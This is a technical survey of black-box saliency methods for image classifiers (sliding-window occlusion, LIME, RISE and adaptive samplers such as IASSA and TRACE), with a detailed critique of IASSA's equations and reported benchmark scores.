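# Adaptive mask sampling in black-box saliency explanations

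## Explaining a prediction by masking its input

A saliency map scores how much each pixel or region of an input mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. Researchers build these maps mostly for image classifiers, networks that take a picture and output a confidence for each class on a fixed list. Some methods compute the map from the network's weights, activations or gradients (how fast the output changes as an internal value changes). A black-box method can only run the model on inputs and read the outputs, so it works on any architecture, including models that outsiders can reach only through an interface.

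Black-box methods mostly work by hiding parts of the input. A mask specifies which parts stay visible, and a query is one run of the model on one masked input. Most methods choose all their masks by a rule fixed before the first query. Adaptive methods use the results of earlier queries to decide what to hide next. They aim to produce a more faithful map, or an equally faithful one with less computation. A map is faithful if it reflects what the model used, rather than what a person would have found important.

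Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a photograph of several sheep for which ResNet50, a widely used classifier, also predicted a cow. The cow score is a single number, so it doesn't show which part of the photograph led to the prediction. Hiding one animal at a time and rerunning the model can locate that part. If the cow score collapses only when the black sheep is hidden, the black sheep was the evidence for "cow". Their saliency map also highlighted the black sheep, and they suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

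*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 existing methods that explain a prediction by removing parts of the input. It describes them as differing in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they use the results to score each feature's influence. The three classic black-box methods for images (sliding-window occlusion, LIME and RISE) all replace hidden pixels with a neutral value and measure the class score. They differ mainly in which parts of the image they hide together and how they summarise the resulting scores.

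### Sliding a grey square

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image, recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, and plotted those probabilities as a map. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was hidden but the ball was visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

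Their second example gives a good reason to test the output directly. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel, so anyone who looked only at the strongest activation would have picked the wrong part.

The number of queries depends on the size of the square and the length of its steps. Petsiuk and colleagues ran the method as a baseline with a 64-by-64-pixel square and steps of 8 pixels. On a 224-by-224 image, that makes 21 positions along each side, or 441 queries if the square stays inside the frame.

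Occlusion's weakness is that it hides only one patch at a time. Suppose a toy model's score is 1 if region A or region B is visible, and 0 if neither is. Hiding either region alone leaves the score at 1, because the other is still visible. Occlusion therefore gives both regions an importance of zero, although they are all the model uses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) encountered this problem with text classifiers in *Why Should I Trust You?* A baseline that removed words one by one did badly at recovering the words that decision trees had used, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

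### Superpixels and a linear fit

Their own method, LIME (short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), hides many regions at once and leaves it to a regression to divide the credit. It starts by cutting the image into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, with a standard segmentation algorithm; *GLIME* (2023) gives Quickshift as an example. A string of zeros and ones then describes each masked image, with 1 for a superpixel that stays and 0 for one that LIME greys out. LIME draws such strings at random, queries the model on the corresponding images, and looks for the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

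Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − w · z′ )²

Here z′ is the string, z is the masked image it produces, f(z) is the model's class score on that image, and w holds one weight per superpixel. The factor π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the masked image and the original grows, so lightly masked images count for more, which is why LIME is called "local". To keep the result readable, LIME gives at most K superpixels a non-zero weight. It picks them with the Lasso, a regression technique that pushes small weights to zero, and then refits their weights by least squares. Assigning each weight to the pixels in its superpixel gives the saliency map.

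LIME does better than the grey square on the toy model. Suppose we drop the distance weighting and the limit on K, add a constant term to the linear fit (a baseline score to which the weights are added), and show each region half the time, independently of the others. The average score is 1 when A is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden, so A gets a weight of 0.5. B gets the same weight, and a region the model ignores gets zero.

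Ribeiro and colleagues showed the method on a picture that Google's Inception network labelled "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, and the superpixels behind the mistaken top label included the fretboard, which makes the error easier to understand. The researchers also trained a deliberately bad wolf-husky classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. After subjects saw explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 of 27 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

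The famous husky experiment measures whether people can use an explanation. Another experiment by the same researchers is better evidence of faithfulness. They trained text classifiers that could use at most ten words for any one prediction, so the correct explanation was known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. No comparable ground truth exists for a deep network on photographs.

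The method's inventors acknowledge two limits. No single superpixel can explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", and a linear fit can fail if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the image. Petsiuk and colleagues added that if the segmentation puts superpixel borders in the wrong place, more queries will not correct them. The LIME software defaulted to 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples when *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used it for comparison.

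### RISE: the average score when a pixel is visible

RISE, or Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, does away with both the segmentation and the regression. Its definition of importance takes one line. Let I be the image, f the class score, and M a random mask that is 1 at visible pixels and 0 at hidden ones, so that I ⊙ M (multiplication pixel by pixel) is the masked image. The importance of a pixel λ is the score one should expect given that the pixel is visible:

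S(λ) = E( f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 )

If a pixel matters, masks that happen to keep it will tend to score higher than masks in general.

To get from the definition to something computable, write the expectation as a sum over all possible masks m, each weighted by its probability given that λ is visible:

S(λ) = Σ f(I ⊙ m) · P( M = m | M(λ) = 1 )

The conditional probability is P(M = m and M(λ) = 1) divided by P(M(λ) = 1). Its numerator equals P(M = m) for masks that show the pixel and zero for masks that hide it, which is just m(λ) · P(M = m). And because M(λ) is either 0 or 1, the denominator equals its mean, E(M(λ)). Put together:

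S(λ) = ( 1 / E(M(λ)) ) · Σ f(I ⊙ m) · m(λ) · P(M = m)

So the saliency map is a weighted sum of the masks themselves, with the model's scores as weights. Nobody can run the model on every mask, but a sum weighted by probabilities is an average, and random draws can estimate an average. RISE draws N masks M₁ to M_N, queries the model once on each, and computes

S(λ) ≈ ( 1 / (N · E(M(λ))) ) · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

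This is a Monte Carlo estimate, so its random error shrinks only with the square root of N, and halving that error takes four times as many queries.

In the toy model, with every region visible half the time, A and B each score 1 because the model's output is always 1 when either is visible. An irrelevant region C scores 0.75 because three in four masks keep A or B visible. RISE therefore ranks the regions correctly, which occlusion could not do. But it also gives an irrelevant region a high score, so individual values on a RISE map mean little, and the useful information is in their order.

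The masks need some care. Switching each pixel on or off independently would produce a kind of speckle, to which classifiers can react erratically, and would leave 2 to the power of 50,176 possible masks for a 224-by-224 image. Petsiuk and colleagues instead used this recipe:

1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid and set each cell to 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly, until each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The enlarged mask measures 256 by 256, one cell more than the image in each direction.
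3. Cut out a 224-by-224 window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels each way.

The coarse grid reduces the number of patterns to 2 to the power of 49, not counting shifts. Interpolation avoids sharp edges that the classifier might classify as objects, and the random offset keeps the cell borders from always falling in the same place. Interpolation also leaves many pixels partly dimmed, with mask values between 0 and 1, so the derivation, which assumes binary masks, only approximates the procedure.

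The formula works for any model that returns a single number, not only classifiers. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied it to image captions, using the probability of the next word as the score. For the caption of a street scene, they could make separate saliency maps for "horse" and "carriage".

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes RISE as embarrassingly parallel because no query has to wait for the answer to another. All the queries can therefore run in a single round, meaning a batch of independent queries. The same taxonomy notes that RISE estimates an expectation over a particular distribution of masks. Changing the grid or the probability changes both the quantity being estimated and the noise in the estimate.

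### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

To say that one map is better than another takes a score. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two that involve no human judgement.

The deletion score tests whether removing the supposedly important pixels destroys the prediction. It is computed by setting pixels to zero in batches, from most to least important, and rerunning the model after each batch. The score is the area under the curve of class confidence against the fraction of pixels removed, and a lower score is better. If the confidence starts at 0.9 and falls in a straight line to zero over the first fifth of the pixels, the area is 0.09. If the same straight-line fall takes all of the pixels, the area is 0.45.

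The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in order of importance, and again takes the area under the confidence curve. Here, a higher score is better. Insertion starts from a blurred image because pixels added to a blank canvas can form shapes with sharp edges, and the classifier might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Blurring makes this less likely. For deletion, blurring a small region removes too little, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

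The pointing game, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), is older and relies on human annotators, who mark the objects in each image. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of the class in question, with a tolerance of 15 pixels in the original set-up. The final score is the share of hits, averaged over classes. It should be compared with a baseline because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, but only 27.7% on the more crowded COCO collection.

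Pointing accuracy does not measure how faithful a map is to the classifier. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful map will highlight the road, and the pointing game will count that as a miss. The deletion and insertion metrics avoid this problem, though they have other weaknesses.

### The results of 2018 and what followed

In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with the two older black-box methods and with Grad-CAM, a white-box method that combines a network's late feature maps according to their gradients. They used the ImageNet validation images, a standard set of labelled photographs, and two classifiers, ResNet50 and the older, weaker VGG16.

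| Method | ResNet50 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

RISE came first in every column. On ResNet50 it led LIME by about 0.014 in deletion and 0.033 in insertion, far more than the variation between three runs of RISE (0.0005 and 0.0006). On VGG16 its lead in deletion was only 0.0034, not much more than the variation of 0.0025.

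The query budgets were very different, though. RISE used 8,000 masks per image on ResNet50 and 4,000 on VGG16, while LIME used 1,000 samples and the sliding window used about 441 positions, by the arithmetic above. The table therefore shows that RISE with many queries beat LIME with few. Any claim about efficiency would need a comparison at equal numbers of queries, which the table doesn't provide.

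In the pointing game, RISE with VGG16 scored 87.33% on PASCAL VOC and 50.71% on COCO, higher than every white-box method in the comparison. With ResNet50 it scored 88.94% and 55.58%, slightly lower than class activation mapping (90.6% and 58.4%), which works only on networks with a suitable final layer.

Petsiuk and colleagues called their method computationally heavy because it needs many forward passes. They suggested sampling fewer masks intelligently, but left this to future work. Adaptive sampling and better fixed designs are two ways to do it. They also showed failures in which the map picked out the right features but still contained background noise, partly because a limited sample of masks only approximates the full average.

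The 2018 ranking has not held up across networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 methods on eight networks, from ResNet-50 to recent vision transformers. A method's rank on one network poorly predicted its rank on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 in the pointing game, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.82, behind LIME (0.94), occlusion (0.95) and Grad-CAM (0.98), while a random point scored about 0.61. On EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose form of attention takes less computation, Grad-CAM fell to 0.55, while RISE scored 0.78 and LIME 0.90. Unlike the black-box methods, Grad-CAM depends on the form of the network's internal features. RISE also had the best average rank for stability under small changes to the input.

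None of this settles which maps are more faithful. The benchmark did not use deletion and insertion scores, and the faithfulness correlation it used did not distinguish between the methods. It did show differences in speed. RISE averaged 0.67 seconds per map, LIME 1.49, occlusion 11.0 and Grad-CAM 0.027, so RISE took about 25 times as long as Grad-CAM, the white-box method.

Researchers still use RISE when they want a reference that does not depend on a model's architecture. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared four families of classifier on maps of defective semiconductor wafers. With each family's customary white-box explainer, deletion scores ranged from 0.211 to 0.525. They then applied RISE to all four, following the 2018 method almost exactly, with 4,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid and each cell kept with probability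 0.5. Every family scored near 0.1. The gap had come from the explainers rather than the classifiers, and RISE beat all the customary methods, at least when removed pixels were set to zero.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images, reports that masking methods still typically need thousands of masks, with a forward pass for each. This is a minor nuisance for a small classifier on a good graphics card, but it can rule the method out for a large model or one billed per call.

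### What a mask can depend on

Papers in this area use "adaptive" loosely, so it helps to ask what information a method needs before it can choose a mask.

A masking method may not need any information about the image to choose its masks. RISE could use the same 4,000 masks for a photograph of sheep and for a wafer map, and Zeiler and Fergus's grey square follows the same path across every image of a given size.

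Drawing the masks may require the image, as in LIME, whose masks follow superpixels that differ from picture to picture. Whether this helps depends on the segmentation. KernelSHAP is a relative of LIME that divides credit by a rule from game theory. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) reports that KernelSHAP did poorly on structured images when it used a common type of superpixel, because the borders cut across the contours of objects and diluted the scores. LIME could segment the image and draw all 1,000 masks before the classifier was loaded, because neither step uses it.

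Choosing masks adaptively may require access to the model's internals. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation* (2020) introduced SISE, which replaces RISE's random masks with masks made from the network's own feature maps, the grids of activations its layers produce. SISE keeps the feature maps with a positive gradient towards the class, enlarges them to the size of the image, and queries the model with each resulting mask. In *Ada-SISE*, Sudhakar, Sattarzadeh and colleagues (2021) noticed that many of the maps SISE kept had gradients close to zero and contributed little. They raised the threshold in each layer using Otsu's method, a standard way to split a histogram into a low and a high group. In a ResNet-50 with 3,904 feature maps across five layers, SISE used about 1,950 maps on average and Ada-SISE about 1,290.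 The time per image fell from 9.21 to 6.29 seconds, and the quality scores barely changed.

That does reduce the work, but although "adaptive" is in the method's full name, only the threshold adapts. Ada-SISE uses the model's activations and gradients, so it is not a black-box method. It also completes its list of masks before the model receives the first masked image, so the model's outputs for masked images don't influence which masks it tries.

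Finally, a method may use the model's scores on earlier masks to choose later ones, and only this counts as adaptive sampling here. In fixed sampling, the rule that generates all N masks does not depend on those scores. In adaptive sampling, the rule for mask t + 1 depends on the scores f(I ⊙ M₁) to f(I ⊙ M_t), either directly or through a saliency map built from them. IASSA, the first attention-guided sampler, redraws its masks from saliency and attention maps. More recently, *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which queries the model with a batch of random masks, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and makes the regions they share more likely to appear in the next batch.

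Masks can also depend on both the image's content and the model's outputs. TRACE's masks depend on both because it works on superpixels and uses the model's outputs, but only the use of outputs makes it adaptive.

An adaptive method can use far fewer queries than RISE and still take longer to finish, because it has to wait for earlier results before choosing new masks. RISE can send all 8,000 of its queries in one round, as many at once as the hardware allows. A sampler that waits for each result before it chooses the next mask needs as many rounds as queries, and one that works in batches, as TRACE does, falls in between.

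## IASSA: masks redrawn from saliency and attention maps

RISE spreads its masks evenly over the image, even when only a small part matters to the prediction. *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations* (Vasu and Long, 2020) proposed IASSA, which scans the whole image once with coarse masks and then places finer masks only where the scan found regions that affect the prediction. Each pass is a single round of model queries, but the next pass can't start until the current one has produced its saliency map.

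IASSA combines adaptive masks with an attention map, which a second neural network computes from the image alone. The map records how much each position in the image resembles every other, and IASSA uses it to adjust the saliency map before choosing where to put the next masks. This makes the results hard to interpret, because an improvement could come from better-placed masks or from what the second network has learned about how objects look.

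### From a coarse scan to finer masks

Vasu and Long worked with images of 224 by 224 pixels. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Slide a window of 45 by 45 pixels over the image in steps of 8 pixels, and query the model on the masked image at each position.
2. Average the masks, weighted by the model's scores, as RISE does. This gives the first saliency map, S₀.
3. Adjust the map with the attention map, at a weight of 0.5.
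4. Keep only the pixels whose adjusted value is above 0.3.
5. Place new masks in that region with a smaller window and a shorter stride, query the model again, and compute the next saliency map.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop when the map no longer changes much or after a fixed number of iterations. The limit in the experiments was 25.

The first pass has 23 window positions along each side, or 529 queries, if the window stays inside the frame. For later passes, Vasu and Long give a "step size" of 1.5 for the window and 0.2 for the stride. These are presumably the number of pixels they subtract after each iteration, since dividing the window by 1.5 each time would shrink it below one pixel within ten iterations. If so, the window measures 15 pixels and the stride 4 after 20 iterations. Covering the whole frame that finely would take 53 positions along each side, or 2,809 queries. If the threshold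 keeps a fifth of the frame, about 560 are enough, roughly as many as in the first pass. Adaptive masks could therefore save work by sampling finely only where the coarse scan found something.

Vasu and Long also say that users can trade quality for time by stopping the loop early. RISE allows the same trade, because its average is usable after any number of masks, though it is noisier with fewer.

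The IASSA paper doesn't state whether the window is the visible part of the image or the hidden part, but it says the sampled regions go to the classifier, which suggests a visible window. If so, each query in the first pass shows the model about 4% of the image. This scan works for a model that needs either region A or region B, where sliding-window occlusion fails, because any window over either region scores 1 and windows elsewhere score 0. But if the model needs both A and B, every window scores 0 unless it covers both, and without such a window the first pass finds nothing to refine. Occlusion works in this case because hiding either region makes the score collapse.

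### A second network supplies the attention

To compute the attention map, Vasu and Long took a network that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs and extracted its features for the input image at four levels. They enlarged the three coarser grids of features to the size of the finest one and stacked all four, so that every position had one long list of numbers. If Φ′ is the table with one row for each position, the attention is

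A = softmax( Φ′ Φ′ᵀ )

The affinity matrix is the product of Φ′ and its transpose. Its entry for positions i and j is large when the same features are strong at both. The entry doesn't depend on the distance between the positions, so two similar patches at opposite corners of the image can have a high affinity, which is why Vasu and Long call the attention "long-range". The matrix grows with the square of the number of positions, so a 56 by 56 grid gives 3,136 rows and columns, or about 9.8 million entries. The softmax, if it works row by row, then turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The module is called "parameter-free" because none of these steps needs further training, although the network that supplies the features does have parameters.

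The idea came from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Parameter-Free Spatial Attention Network for Person Re-Identification*. They wanted to recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras, where a change of viewpoint can hide the most informative detail. They added a spatial attention layer that fed relations between distant parts of the image back into the network. Their model therefore computed the attention itself, whereas in IASSA it comes from outside the model being explained.

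Vasu and Long combine the two maps because the saliency map reflects the model's output, while the attention map adds spatial constraints from the image's features. They hope the combination will show the regions important to the model while following the boundaries of objects. They ask whether a good explanation should represent what the classifier uses or match objects in a way that encourages people to trust it, and they aim for both. They call what the attention map adds "objectness".

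A moving square gives a blurry map. If a classifier relies on a dog's head, its evidence probably ends near the edge of the head, so sharpening the map along that edge could remove an error that the coarse window introduced. But the second network has no information about how much of the dog the classifier used. If a classifier recognises guitars by the fretboard alone, and the guitar's body has similar features, the attention will spread saliency from the fretboard to the body. The map will then look better but be less faithful to the classifier.

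IASSA is still a black-box method, but its final map no longer depends only on the explained model's outputs. Vasu and Long argue that features from several levels give "a true explanation" of how the complete network perceives the image. At most, this is true of the network that supplied the features. It would be true of the explained model only if the two networks were the same, and the method would then need access to the model's activations.

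One of their examples illustrates the risk. For the class "snowboard", the LIME and RISE maps left it unclear whether the person in the picture contributed to the prediction, while IASSA highlighted the snowboard. In the preprint of the same title, Vasu and Long (2019) concluded that the model looks at the snowboard to classify the image. The published version has only the weaker claim that IASSA clearly points at the snowboard, which is all the example supports. Photographs of snowboards usually include people, so the classifier may well have used the person. If it did, the LIME and RISE maps were more faithful. Hiding the person and querying the model again would have tested this directly.

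A broader check would be to randomize the model's weights and see whether the map changes. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, did this for their own method, which uses gradients to search for the most important region of a given size. They randomized VGG16's weights layer by layer, from the last to the first, and their maps changed significantly. Vasu and Long did not report such a test for IASSA. Its attention map would be identical for a trained classifier and a random one, so it could impose the outlines of objects even on a map made from meaningless scores.

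### A probable sign error and an unclear threshold

The rule for adjusting the map appears in print as

S′ = β S + (β − 1) A × S

where S is the saliency map, S′ the adjusted map, A the attention and β a weight that Vasu and Long set to 0.5. With that setting, β − 1 is −0.5, so the rule subtracts the attention term. This contradicts its stated purpose, which is to guide saliency towards pixels that correlate with one another. Most likely the factor should be 1 − β.

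A has one row and one column for each position, so A × S reads naturally as a matrix product, which gives each position the average saliency of the positions that resemble it. Suppose that a classifier relies on the front half of a dog, that the second network represents all parts of the dog as equally similar, and that the background resembles only itself.

| Region | Saliency S | Average over similar pixels, A × S | Adjusted value with 1 − β | Adjusted value as printed |
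|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front half of the dog | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Back half of the dog | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Background | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With the plus sign, the whole dog passes the threshold of 0.3 and the background doesn't. With the sign as printed, nothing passes, and the back half of the dog ends up below the background. The example also illustrates the worry about objectness. The back half's saliency of 0.2 was too low to pass on the model's evidence alone, and it passes only because it looks like the front half.

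The preprint has the same sign, so the mistake is not a late typesetting error. Vasu and Long refer readers to their source code, and anyone re-implementing the method should check the sign there before relying on the equation.

The threshold is also unclear, because values on a RISE-style map depend heavily on how confident the model is about masked images in general. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, found that one RISE map ranged from 0.016 to 0.023 and another from 0.375 to 0.550. A fixed threshold of 0.3 would discard all of the first map and keep all of the second. IASSA presumably rescales each map first, but Vasu and Long don't describe how. They also don't make clear which output they average, since the text refers to confidence scores but a diagram refers to logits, the raw values that a network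 converts into probabilities.

Hatakeyama and colleagues also corrected the shifting scale, though too late for IASSA to use the fix. They subtracted the average score when a pixel is hidden from the average score when it is visible. In the toy model that needs A or B, with each region visible half the time, A gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and an irrelevant region gets 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. On every map, a value near zero now means that showing the pixel barely changes the average score. In the code, the correction replaces one weight in RISE's sum.

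The largest gap in the paper is where to place the new masks, and two careful implementations could behave quite differently as a result. In the equations, the next set of masks is the region above the threshold. Read literally, this is a single mask, which can't be used to rank the pixels inside it. The remarks about a shrinking window suggest that the window slides around within the region, but the paper doesn't specify whether it may cross the border or what happens to the rest of the image. It is also unclear whether each new map replaces the previous one or adds to it. If it replaces it, and no window lands outside the region, then pixels that the first scan missed can return only through the attention term.

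### The scores on MS-COCO

Vasu and Long compared IASSA with LIME and RISE on MS-COCO, the COCO collection used in the 2018 pointing game. People have outlined the objects in its images. The comparison used the deletion score, the insertion score, the pointing game and two measures of overlap between the thresholded map and the human outline. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area they share by the area covered by at least one of them. The F-1 score divides twice the shared area by the sum of their areas.

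| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | F-1 | IoU | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.901 | 0.99 | 0.154 | 0.097 | 0.165 |
| RISE | 0.185 | 1.0 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.25 |
| IASSA | 0.188 | 1.0 | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.42 |

IASSA scores best on the three measures that compare the map with human annotations. On the two that test the map against the model, RISE has a marginally better deletion score and the insertion scores are equal. Vasu and Long did not report variation between runs, so the 0.003 gap in deletion may be noise. These results suggest that IASSA matches human annotations better than both older methods and is about as faithful to the model as RISE, although Vasu and Long describe it as outperforming both.

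Even that may be too generous, because several numbers are hard to believe. An insertion score of exactly 1.0 requires full confidence at every step, including the first, when the model receives only a blurred image. Petsiuk and colleagues measured about 0.73 for RISE on ImageNet with ResNet50. Perhaps Vasu and Long rescaled the curves. Whatever the cause, the insertion score can't show which of two methods is better when both score 1.0.

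LIME's deletion score of 0.90 is just as odd. It means the classifier's confidence stayed near its original level until nearly all the pixels were gone, even though the pixels LIME ranked as most important were removed first. In the 2018 comparison on ImageNet, LIME scored 0.12 with ResNet50. Different images and a different classifier could explain some of the gap, but hardly a factor of seven.

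The overlap scores for RISE, an F-1 of 0.138 and an IoU of 0.137, also look inconsistent. For any single image, F-1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.137 corresponds to an F-1 of 0.24. The average F-1 over many images can be lower, but it would be this close to the average IoU only if almost every map either matched the outline perfectly or missed it altogether, which would be very strange for RISE. If RISE's IoU is correct and fairly even across images, its F-1 should be about 0.24, the same as IASSA's, and one of IASSA's clearest advantages disappears. This assumes that Vasu and Long computed both measures on the same maps and averaged them the same way.

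### Why RISE scored 0.25 in the pointing game

IASSA's largest gain over RISE is in the pointing game, where it scores 0.42 and RISE scores 0.25. But Petsiuk and colleagues had reported higher scores than IASSA's for RISE on the same dataset, 55.58% with ResNet50 and 50.71% with VGG16.

Results from outside the original RISE team also support the higher figures. Fong and colleagues re-implemented the benchmark and measured 54.7% with ResNet50 and 50.8% with VGG16, averaged over three runs. In the same set-up, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 27.8%. The RISE baseline in the IASSA comparison therefore did worse than a rule that uses neither the image nor the model.

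The protocols probably differed, but it is hard to tell how. Petsiuk and colleagues used the classifiers from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* and made a map for each object category in the image, so annotators had marked the target of each map. Vasu and Long give the same basic rule for a hit, but they don't specify how many images they used, what data the classifier was trained on, which class they explained in each image, or how many masks they used for RISE.

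Any of these choices could lower the score. Explaining only the classifier's top prediction would leave the map without a proper target when that prediction was wrong. Running RISE with far fewer than the 8,000 masks used in 2018 could let noise move the map's highest point off the object. Dropping the original 15-pixel tolerance would count near misses as failures, especially for small objects.

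A stricter protocol would also lower the score for pointing at the centre, so comparing figures from different papers can't prove that RISE was set up badly. IASSA might also have scored well above 55% under the usual protocol. Still, a baseline that loses more than half of its published accuracy needs an explanation, and Vasu and Long don't discuss the drop. Until someone runs both methods under the standard protocol, IASSA's 17-point lead is weak evidence that it locates objects better.

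### Dividing by the size of the map

Vasu and Long argue that their method's merit shows fully only at what they call the pixel level, where they divide each score by the number of activated pixels, those with the top 30% of the activation. This is meant to keep a map from scoring well just because it covers a large area that happens to include the object. At this level, IASSA scores 17.8 in the pointing game against 9.0 for RISE, and 35.3 in insertion against 28.9, all in units of 0.00001. Their deletion scores are nearly equal, at 5.51 for IASSA and 5.54 for RISE.

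Dividing the insertion score by area favours small maps whether or not they are more faithful. If two maps both have an insertion score of 0.7, one with 2,000 activated pixels gets 35 and one with 4,000 gets 17.5. For deletion, lower is better, so the division favours large maps. If both maps have a deletion score of 0.2, the smaller one gets 10 and the larger one 5. IASSA's insertion lead at this level comes entirely from the division, since both methods scored 1.0 before it.

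The same effect makes the results over time harder to interpret. At the image level, performance peaked at about iteration 15 and then declined. At the pixel level, every measure except deletion kept improving up to iteration 25. Vasu and Long suggest that deletion was the exception because "model-dependent saliency" had less influence. If they are right, the later maps reflect the attention more and the classifier less, which would make them less faithful. But a map that simply shrank from one iteration to the next would produce the same pattern, because the division would raise all the scores, and deletion is the only measure for which a higher score is worse.

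### Decline after iteration 15, and lines in the maps

Vasu and Long attribute the decline at the image level to oversampling, but they don't test this with an experiment. The shrinking window is another possible explanation. It measures about 22 pixels after 15 iterations and 9 after 24. If the window is the visible part of the image, the model receives about 1% of the image at 15 iterations and less than 0.2% at 24. Its scores on such small pieces may reveal little about how it classified the whole image. Repeated use of the attention map could also contribute to the decline, since each iteration spreads the saliency a little further over similar pixels.

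Whatever its cause, the decline is awkward for a method that is supposed to run until it converges. More masks bring a RISE map closer to the average that defines it, but a user who keeps running IASSA gets a worse map and has no signal to stop at 15, which was chosen from the scores on MS-COCO.

The plots of these scores also suggest that the later iterations matter less than one might expect. The pointing game axis runs only from 0.42 to 0.46 for iterations 5 to 25. The score was therefore already well above RISE's 0.25 at iteration 5, the earliest plotted, and changed by only a few hundredths over the next twenty. The deletion axis starts at 0.2, above the 0.188 in the results table, so the plots and the table may not come from the same run.

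Some of the maps contain straight lines unrelated to the image. Vasu and Long show examples for the classes "handbag" and "oven", where the map may be accurate but the lines make it ambiguous. They attribute the lines to a mismatch between window size and stride, and the arithmetic supports this. The window size (45) is not a multiple of the stride (8), so away from the edges, some rows and columns of pixels lie under five window positions and others under six. One pixel may therefore lie under 25 windows and a near neighbour under 36. Unless the method divides each pixel's total by the number of windows covering it, the difference appears as stripes. RISE avoids a fixed pattern like this by shifting each mask at random. Vasu and Long planned to look for other, faster sampling methods that could draw on a larger region at a time.

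One iteration of IASSA took about 0.8 seconds on average with ResNet-50 and batches of 256 images, so a map needs about 12 seconds for 15 iterations and 20 seconds for all 25. According to Vasu and Long, most of that time went into loading the feature network, and better engineering might remove much of it. They recommend IASSA for "speed-critical" systems and expect sampling around important regions to make the map converge faster. But they report neither the total number of queries nor any running times for LIME and RISE, so their results don't show whether IASSA reaches a given quality with less computation than LIME or RISE.

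### No run without the attention map

Vasu and Long varied only the number of iterations. They kept the attention weight and the threshold fixed, so none of their runs isolates the effect of the adaptive masks alone.

Such a run would have been easy, because setting β to 1 removes the attention term whichever sign is correct. The loop then becomes an adaptive sampler that depends only on the model's scores, and comparing it with RISE at an equal number of queries would measure the benefit of adaptive masks. A second run could apply the attention map once to a finished RISE map, without adaptive masks. If that also brought the pointing score close to 0.42, most of the improvement would be due to the second network.

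This matters because IASSA improves on every measure that involves human outlines but on neither of the two that involve only the model. An attention map that spreads saliency over whole objects would probably have this effect. Better-placed masks might also have it, by sharpening the map, but then one would also hope for some improvement in deletion.

Vasu and Long describe β as controlling how much the attention influences IASSA's final explanation, so the second network's attention does more than guide the choice of masks. Using it only to choose masks would be easier to defend, because the final map would still come from the model's outputs. Poorly chosen masks could waste queries or leave a region untested, but they couldn't add saliency to a part of the object that had no effect on the model's output.

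A comparison by other researchers could have settled some of this. Hatakeyama and colleagues, who extended RISE to show which colours matter to a prediction, mentioned IASSA among related methods in October 2020, but in their experiments they compared their own method only with LIME and RISE.

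## What happens to the estimate when masks depend on earlier answers

A RISE score is an average over random masks, so it depends on how often each mask is drawn. A sampler that begins to favour some masks therefore changes both the quantity being estimated and the noise in the estimate. In IASSA, for example, Vasu and Long redraw the masks after each pass and apply RISE's average to them unchanged.

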